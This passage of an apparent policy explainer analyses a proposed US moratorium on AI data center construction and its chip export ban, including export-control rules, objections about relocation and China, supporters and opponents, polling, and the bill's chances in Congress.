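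The bill also has no waiver. Unless Ireland's and Japan's laws qualified, Microsoft couldn't send AI servers to its own data center in Ireland, and the Pentagon couldn't send them to a base in Japan. The Secretary could soften the ban only by finding a country's laws comparable, so an administration that disliked the ban would be tempted to do that for nearly every country.

If the Secretary did enforce the ban, violators would probably face serious penalties. The Commerce Department would presumably add the ban to its existing export regulations, and willful violations of those can lead to 20 years in prison. The construction moratorium has no similar penalties.

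### The chip rules in late 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep them from China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips around the world. The terms differed for different groups of countries, but the government never enforced the rule.

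The Trump administration had been rejecting nearly all applications to send advanced chips to China, but it loosened that policy in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading model. The exporter has to show that American customers won't face delays, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau also can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers.

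Other rules became tighter. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries need licenses for advanced chips wherever they operate, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). In November, it issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will divert chips. American companies operating in those five countries don't need a license if they meet reporting requirements.

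The November rule also deals with cloud computing. BIS had concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power isn't an export, so a Chinese company could legally use chips in Malaysia that it couldn't have imported, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that will provide Chinese companies with a "significant" amount of computing.

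BIS sets that amount at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach that amount. With their servers and cooling, they would draw about 1 MW, a twentieth of the size threshold in the moratorium bill's hardware test.

| Destination of a leading AI chip | Rules in December 2026 | Moratorium bill |
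|---|---|---|
| Germany | No license for most buyers | Ban, unless the Secretary finds its laws comparable |
| Malaysia | License, except for qualifying American companies | Ban |
| United Arab Emirates | License | Ban |
| China | License, which officials will normally refuse | Ban |

The bill would therefore change little for China but a great deal for America's allies. It would also cover far more hardware than the current controls, which depend largely on how powerful a chip is.

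The bill is narrower than current policy in some respects. It has no rule about who may rent computing power, so if Germany's laws qualified, the bill would let an exporter send chips to a German data center that served Chinese companies. The November rule requires a license for that if the amount of computing is significant. The bill also wouldn't cover the machines that make chips, because they are used in factories rather than data centers. Existing controls on those machines would stay in place, and they probably matter more to China's long-term capacity than any shipment of finished chips.

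### Would companies just build abroad?

One objection to the moratorium is that companies would build the same data centers abroad. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* argues that construction would shift to places with weaker environmental standards, and that the United States would lose its leverage over data centers on its own soil.

A strong argument against a construction ban alone is that a developer that couldn't build in Texas would have an obvious reason to try Alberta or Abu Dhabi. As Asterisk acknowledges, the bill tries to prevent this with the export ban. An AI company would have little use for a data center in Alberta if it couldn't put chips in it.

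Whether the export ban would keep data centers from moving abroad depends on how it treats chips that never enter the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 chip in Taiwan, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. If TSMC's customers sent chips straight from Taiwan to Canada, the shipment would not be an export from the United States. It could still be a reexport, because the 2018 act defines that term to cover shipments between two foreign countries of any item subject to US export controls.

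Foreign-made chips can be subject to those controls under the foreign direct product rule. Broadly, the rule covers chips that foreign factories make with certain American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories all depend on American tools, so the rule lets the US government restrict chips even when they are made and sold abroad. The version for advanced AI chips applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

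The ban would therefore reach nearly all the chips that companies use to train leading models outside China. It would cover other hardware less completely. For example, a storage drive that a Korean company makes and ships to France may not be subject to US controls, in which case section 4 wouldn't apply, even if the drive fits the section's broad definition of hardware. Such gaps would matter less than gaps in chip coverage, since drives and switches can't substitute for AI chips.

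Companies would still have some ways around the ban. They could ship as many chips abroad as possible during the months Congress spent debating the bill. They could rent existing data centers overseas, because the bill doesn't address remote access. They could also smuggle chips. BIS already worries about diversion through five countries, and under a worldwide ban it would have to watch nearly every country. It would also have to deal with many more buyers who had done nothing wrong and would resent the restriction.

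Companies could also get around the export ban legally. If Denmark, for example, passed laws comparable to everything on the list, American companies could send chips there and build as much as Denmark allowed, while the moratorium still blocked construction in Texas. The sponsors might be content with this, because the data centers would go to a country with strict rules, the opposite of what Asterisk warns about. But few governments are likely to rewrite their tax, labor and energy laws to attract data centers.

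On balance, the export ban addresses most of the objection that data centers would move abroad, if the administration enforces it. A reader who replied to Asterisk similarly argued that the ban makes the bill the closest thing to an AI pause that anyone in office has proposed.

### Would China pull ahead?

The other objection is that a moratorium would help China. On the day Sanders introduced the bill, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called a moratorium "idiocy" and predicted that "China is going to move quicker," according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). Senator John Fetterman called it "China First" (Fox News' *Fetterman slams AI data center moratorium proposal*), and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared it to "a complete capitulation" (The Washington Times (2026)).

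The export ban is meant to address some of these concerns, according to Deseret News' *Lawmakers want to ban AI data centers* (2026). Sen. Bernie Sanders's office promised in its March announcement that the bill "will stop a global race" by cutting off exports to countries without safeguards. That would be true if every country in the race needed American chips, but China, the country critics worry about, needs them less than the others do.

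An American export ban is a weak threat to China, which was already getting few American chips at the end of 2026, partly by choice. Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and then stopped shipping them, AsiaOne reported. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into the mainland.

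The ban would make it illegal to deliver those 600,000 chips. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so handing the chips to a new user there or on the mainland would be an in-country transfer. But the United States couldn't physically stop a truck from crossing the border, and could only punish companies that do business with Americans.

China's own production is harder to judge. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce no more than 200,000 that year. That is a third of the Hong Kong stockpile, and Huawei's chips were less powerful than the H200. The estimate is now old, and Chinese output has probably grown a lot. By August 2026 Chinese-made chips dominated the domestic market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). But both governments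 had been limiting the competition, so market share is weak evidence of how many chips China can make or how good they are.

The United States starts with a large lead in AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, estimated that in March 2025 the country had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers the study tracked, and China about 15%. The sample covered at most a fifth of the world's capacity, so the five-to-one ratio is rough.

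If the moratorium froze American capacity at that ratio, China would catch up in about seven years if its capacity grew by 25% a year, four years at 50%, and a little over two if it doubled every year. It could take longer if the courts let existing American sites install faster chips. Limited chip production would probably keep China from doubling its capacity every year at first, but a moratorium with no end date would give it time to build more factories.

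So Warner is right that the U.S. lead over China would shrink, though the moratorium wouldn't by itself make China build faster. The United States would probably still be well ahead after a one-year pause, but might not be after a five-year one.

The more effectively the export ban prevents relocation, the stronger the objection about China becomes. Without the ban, some of the data centers that couldn't be built in Texas would be built in Canada, Britain or Japan, and much of the lost capacity would stay in friendly countries. The ban would largely stop those countries from adding computing power too, leaving China as the main place still doing so.

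The ban could also help Chinese companies sell abroad. A Gulf government that couldn't buy from Nvidia would have a strong reason to buy from Huawei. Huawei might have few chips to export for a while, since Chinese companies want more computing than they can get, but it would have foreign buyers once it had more chips. Nvidia would lose most of its foreign AI chip sales and much of its American market, so it would have less money to design new chips.

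The United States also needs its allies' help to contain China's chip industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government blocks their sale to China, partly at Washington's urging. The Dutch government might be less willing to do so if the United States treated the Netherlands and China alike. Congress wrote in the 2018 act's statement of policy that export controls work best when countries adopt them together.

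### Could the ban bring China to the table?

Sanders's second reply doesn't depend on chips. Asked about China at the March press conference, he said that "in a sane world" American and Chinese leaders would sit down together to keep the technology from destroying humanity. The Washington Times reported that he also argues the Chinese are worried about AI. If both countries slowed down, neither would have to fear falling behind. Hassabis and Amodei have said they could support this kind of pause.

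The argument is serious for someone who thinks AI may escape human control, because winning a race doesn't help if the winner can't control what it has built. But an uncontrollable system would be just as dangerous if a Chinese company built it, so an American freeze reduces the danger only if it slows the world's most advanced AI work or persuades China to slow down too.

The bill does little to persuade China to stop building data centers. No clause directs the president to negotiate, and a Chinese promise to stop wouldn't satisfy section 4, which requires a country to have the laws that would lift the American moratorium. China could adopt an identical moratorium, with inspectors at every site, and still fail because it had no independent unions. Asterisk similarly criticizes the bill for tying chip exports to American domestic priorities, "many of which have nothing to do with AI safety."

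The export ban might achieve more if it set fewer conditions for other countries. Congress could keep the restrictions for countries without AI safety laws, drop the conditions on wealth, unions and electricity bills, and exempt any country that joined a pause both sides could verify. Britain or Japan might accept those terms to keep buying American chips. China would still have to decide that the technology's dangers outweighed the benefits of leading in AI.

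## Who supports and opposes the bill, and could it pass?

Few members of Congress have formally backed the bill. Sanders introduced the Senate version alone, and the House version had 15 sponsors by the end of August, all Democrats. The latest to join were LaMonica McIver of New Jersey, Maxine Waters and Mark DeSaulnier of California, Shomari Figures of Alabama and Kweisi Mfume of Maryland, according to LegiScan.

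On November 17, two weeks after the elections, Food & Water Watch hosted a press conference outside the Capitol where current and incoming House members urged Congress to pass the bill. Jim McGovern, an original cosponsor, said the president and the White House were "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI," the Times Republican reported. Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about high energy prices, the strain on the grid and pollution. Two newly elected Democrats, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, also called for a moratorium.

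Food & Water Watch's reasons are mostly environmental. The form letter in the group's *Congress* covers water, energy bills, climate change and disrupted communities, but not the job losses or the threat to human survival that take up much of the bill's findings. The letter says that data centers' energy demand is expected to triple by 2028. That is near the top of the range in Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, which projected 2028 use at 1.8 to 3.3 times the 2023 level.

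Demand Progress and People Power United are among the other groups campaigning for the bill, according to Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act"*.

### The industry's case

The industry argues that a halt would limit internet capacity and lead to job losses. Its largest trade group, the Data Center Coalition, has set up a nonprofit called America Connects to run advertisements in at least eight states. Heatmap reported that one ad aimed at Texans, with more than 12 million views, begins "Our paychecks, our hospitals, our national security – all run through data centers." The ad also promises high-paying jobs and billions in taxes. Josh Levi, the coalition's chief executive, wouldn't tell Heatmap the campaign's budget.

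The argument about capacity is partly right. The moratorium wouldn't cut any hospital off from its records, since existing data centers could keep running. But the hardware test would also apply to many large sites that mostly run databases. A cloud company with a full site in Virginia would have to put new customers elsewhere, and after a few years it might run out of space. Supporters can answer that the bill is aimed at AI, but a narrower definition would make that answer more convincing.

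The industry is right that many construction workers would lose work as soon as the ban began. Sanders replies that AI threatens far more jobs than data centers create. Those job losses are much less certain, and the bill would prevent them only if the pause led to laws that protected workers. The advertised tax revenue also looks less impressive given the sales tax exemptions that states grant these companies.

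Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist, told Newsweek that electricity customers have a legitimate complaint but called a nationwide moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response." He said developers should pay the extra costs of the power they need.

### Trump and the Republicans

President Trump is a bigger obstacle than the industry because he can veto the bill. On August 31 he posted that communities would reject data centers only if they "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Davidson and Brugger, 2026, *Republicans struggle for footing on data center response ahead of midterms*). Two days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that "data centers don't use water" (Davidson, 2026, *Messaging on data centers is hard. This committee offers a safe space*), though Berkeley Lab estimates that they use billions of gallons a year on site.

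Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has had the House bill since June. He prefers bills that make data centers pay for the power and water systems they need. *Daily on Energy* reported on November 18 that he "remains firmly opposed" to a pause (Patteson and Merino, 2026).

Other Republicans were more worried about their voters. Davidson and Brugger reported that Rob Bresnahan, who was running for reelection in a competitive Pennsylvania district, said communities were "begging us for help." Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums.

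After the election, Senator Josh Hawley went further and became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium, according to a November 11 Washington Examiner story that VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* reproduces. He listed the moratorium in a post on X, between defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. His spokesperson said it should last until Congress passes a "bill of rights" guaranteeing taxpayers no rate increases. That guarantee corresponds to roughly one of the eight conditions in the Sanders bill, so Hawley's moratorium could end without any law on AI safety, unions or wealth.

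### Democrats disagree about a halt

On June 24, the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced her bill, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, called for a national moratorium. He spoke at a committee session on more modest legislation, according to Siegel's *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (2026). He wanted the moratorium to last until Congress could ensure that data centers don't harm "our nation's air, water, and power bills," as quoted in Food & Water Watch's *Representative Pallone*. This condition, like Hawley's, is much narrower than the bill's list of conditions. Pallone wasn't among the bill's sponsors in late August.

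A month later, Pallone told Siegel that if he became chair, he would pursue "federal guardrails" first, with a moratorium as the fallback. He thought he and New York were "both kind of saying the same thing" in a different order. But the order matters, because companies could build while Congress negotiated under Pallone's plan but would have to wait under the bill.

By then, his staff had spent four months meeting with companies including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta about their projects. The threat of a moratorium might make those companies more willing to accept pollution rules, but the threat is fairly weak while Trump can veto a moratorium.

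Few senior Democrats followed Pallone. Kathy Castor, who led the House bill on electricity costs, said she understood his position but added, "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now.'" Siegel and Portuondo (2026) report in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said a moratorium was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment." Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told union leaders on July 14 that his caucus wanted data centers to pay their fair share but had "not said, 'Don't build data centers.'"

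Neither leader appears to have endorsed a moratorium since the election, although Sanders has pressed them. According to Newsweek, he posted that most Americans want one and that there are "no more excuses, Democrats must deliver."

The disagreement may carry into the next presidential primary, in which Ocasio-Cortez and Representative Ro Khanna of California are both potential candidates. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) contrasts her bill with Khanna's resolution for a "Data Center Bill of Rights."

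### What the polls asked

Support for a moratorium ranges from about a quarter of voters to well over half, depending on the question. In two polls from May, many more voters supported a national halt than opposed one. Embold Research conducted the first for Heatmap. The second came from Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

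In a July poll, voters could choose either to "halt the construction of all new data centers" with a moratorium or to set clear rules on transparency, community input, public benefit funding and electric bills while "allowing responsible data centers to be built." Morning Consult ran the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, which published the results as ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026).

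| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milltown, May 10–20 | 6,872 registered voters | Support or oppose a moratorium on new data centers | 49% support, 16% oppose, 27% neither |
| Heatmap, May 15–28 | 4,118 registered voters | Support or oppose a nationwide halt to new construction | Democrats 66% to 19%, independents 58% to 21%, Republicans 55% to 28% |
| ARI, July 17–19 | 2,202 registered voters | Clear rules or a halt to all new data centers | 57% rules, 23% halt, 9% neither |

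Many people seem willing to support a moratorium when it is the only remedy offered but prefer rules when given the choice, which makes the results less contradictory than they look. ARI's wording probably exaggerated the difference, because it attached four popular protections to one option and none to the other. But when ARI asked about a proposed data center that had to disclose its electricity use, pay for its infrastructure and go through public review, only 24% still wanted to stop it, which suggests that about a quarter of voters oppose new data centers on almost any terms.

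None of these questions described the bill, which combines the two options by halting construction until Congress writes rules. They also didn't mention that the halt would have no end date or that the rules would have to cover AI products, wealth and union jobs. The polls show that a moratorium has a fair amount of support among voters, including Republicans, but they don't show how many would support this bill.

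The think tank Third Way used a smaller poll to argue against a moratorium. In *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?*, Becker and Sagatelova (2026) concluded from a survey of 1,000 registered voters that support "doesn't extend far beyond the Beltway." They report that 48% thought a temporary ban would lower electricity prices, while 61% thought making technology companies pay more would lower them for working people. These results don't establish their conclusion, because a voter who doubted that a ban would lower prices could still want one over concerns about water or AI. Their finding that a ban ranked 15th among 17 ways to cut electricity costs is more useful, since it suggests that voters worried mainly about bills would accept a different measure.

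An October poll also suggests that companies can weaken support for statewide moratoriums by promising to cover electricity costs and limit local environmental damage (Chalfant, 2026, *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*).

Opposing a nearby data center is different from supporting a ban, though commentators often treat the two as the same. In a Gallup poll, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), seven in ten Americans opposed one locally. After the election, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put opposition among 1,045 likely voters at 57%, up from 52% in the summer.

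People who oppose a data center next door may accept one two counties away, or may not want Washington to decide. In June, Rasmussen asked 1,129 likely voters whether Congress should regulate construction "at a national level" or leave the issue "to state and local governments," according to Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026). Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* concluded that voters didn't want Congress involved.

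### State and local pauses

State and local governments have done more than Congress to stop data center construction. New York Governor Hochul, a Democrat, initially resisted a statewide pause and called data centers "a local decision for municipalities," Heatmap reported. The legislature passed a one-year pause on permits anyway, and in July she ordered a pause of her own. Maine's Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a moratorium.

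Local pauses are more common. Montgomery County, Maryland, adopted an 18-month pause, and New Orleans paused data centers in July, according to Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026). Opposition also extends to conservative areas. In New Florence, a Missouri town of fewer than 1,000 people in a very conservative county, residents have sued to stop an Amazon project across from a site where Google plans to invest $15 billion.

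Rashida Tlaib's June amendment would apply only to AI data centers on federal land, but on that land it would be stricter than the bill because it would shut existing sites.

| Measure | What it would stop or has stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium bill | Construction and upgrades of AI data centers nationwide | Until a later act of Congress |
| New York's order | State environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more | Up to one year |
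| Montgomery County, Maryland | New data centers in the county | 18 months |
| Oldham County, Kentucky | Applications to build or expand | Indefinite |
| Tlaib's amendment | Operation of AI data centers on federal land | Shutdown within 30 days, then removal |

A developer can avoid a local pause by moving to the next county, so local pauses do limited damage to the industry. They may protect a town's wells, but they do little to slow AI as long as other towns allow data centers. The federal bill would prevent such moves within the United States. It would also block data centers in communities that want them for the tax revenue, at least until Congress lifted the ban.

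Voters in ten states considered 41 ballot measures on data centers in November, and in all but one they supported some kind of restriction or ban, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). These votes are better evidence of public opinion than a poll because they had consequences. But the measures concerned states and towns, and people who voted for a restriction may not support a national halt.

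Edwards also cites a Newsweek analysis that found the lawmakers most eager to speed up construction were the most likely to lose. But Democrats won the election in a landslide, so some of those lawmakers may have lost simply because they were Republicans.

### Could it pass?

Both bills will almost certainly lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, because only a month remains to enact them. On December 1, Congress moved in the other direction by approving BAAJA, the package meant to speed up energy and infrastructure projects.

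Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would have to introduce new bills in the next Congress and sign up cosponsors again. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that someone would probably propose a similar measure but that it was unclear "how much steam it will gain."

The bill's chances in the House look better than before. Democrats won a large majority, and Pallone is in line to chair the committee that handled the House bill, so he could give a new one a hearing and a vote. McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which decides which bills reach the floor and on what terms. But that committee normally does what the speaker wants, and Jeffries, the likely speaker, hasn't endorsed a moratorium. Supporters could bypass him with a discharge petition, which forces a floor vote if 218 members sign it.

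They are far short of that number. The 15 sponsors, Pallone, Pingree, Hamawy and Lawrence make 19, and Becker and Sagatelova list two other House Democrats, Maxwell Frost and Pramila Jayapal, as backing a moratorium, which brings the total to 21. At least two of the 21, Bonnie Watson Coleman and Jesús García, are retiring. Some members who kept quiet before the election may now sign on, but the bill would need about ten times as many supporters.

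Passage would be harder in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and Democrats will have fewer than 60 seats. In September, even the mild House bill on electricity costs fell three votes short, mainly because Democrats wanted something stronger. A moratorium would need votes from every Democrat and several Republicans. Hawley, the only Republican senator on record as supporting a federal halt, wants a different version.

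Democrats could avoid the filibuster through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. But Senate rules bar provisions from reconciliation bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a construction ban would almost certainly fail that test. A tax on data centers would have a much better chance of qualifying. A simple majority could also abolish the filibuster, but Democrats would be unlikely to do that for a bill their own leader hasn't endorsed.

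Trump would very likely veto the bill if it passed both chambers. Overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. The next Congress ends on January 3, 2029, 17 days before Trump's term does. Unless he changes his mind, the bill's earliest realistic chance is probably in the Congress that begins that month, under a new president.

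Narrower measures could pass sooner. Trump said he would have signed the electricity bill, so a somewhat stronger version might pass if Republicans wanted to respond to their losses. Edwards describes two other bills that would let companies keep building data centers. The GRID Savings Act would make data centers that demand at least 150 MW cover the associated grid costs, and Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act would keep new ones of 20 MW or more off the grid.

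Democrats could also use spending bills, which Congress has to pass every year. Pingree is in line to chair the House subcommittee that funds the Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land. A clause in the department's spending bill could forbid it to spend money on approving data centers on that land. This would stop only a small part of the industry's construction and would normally expire after a year. Trump could veto that bill too, but he would also be rejecting the department's funding.
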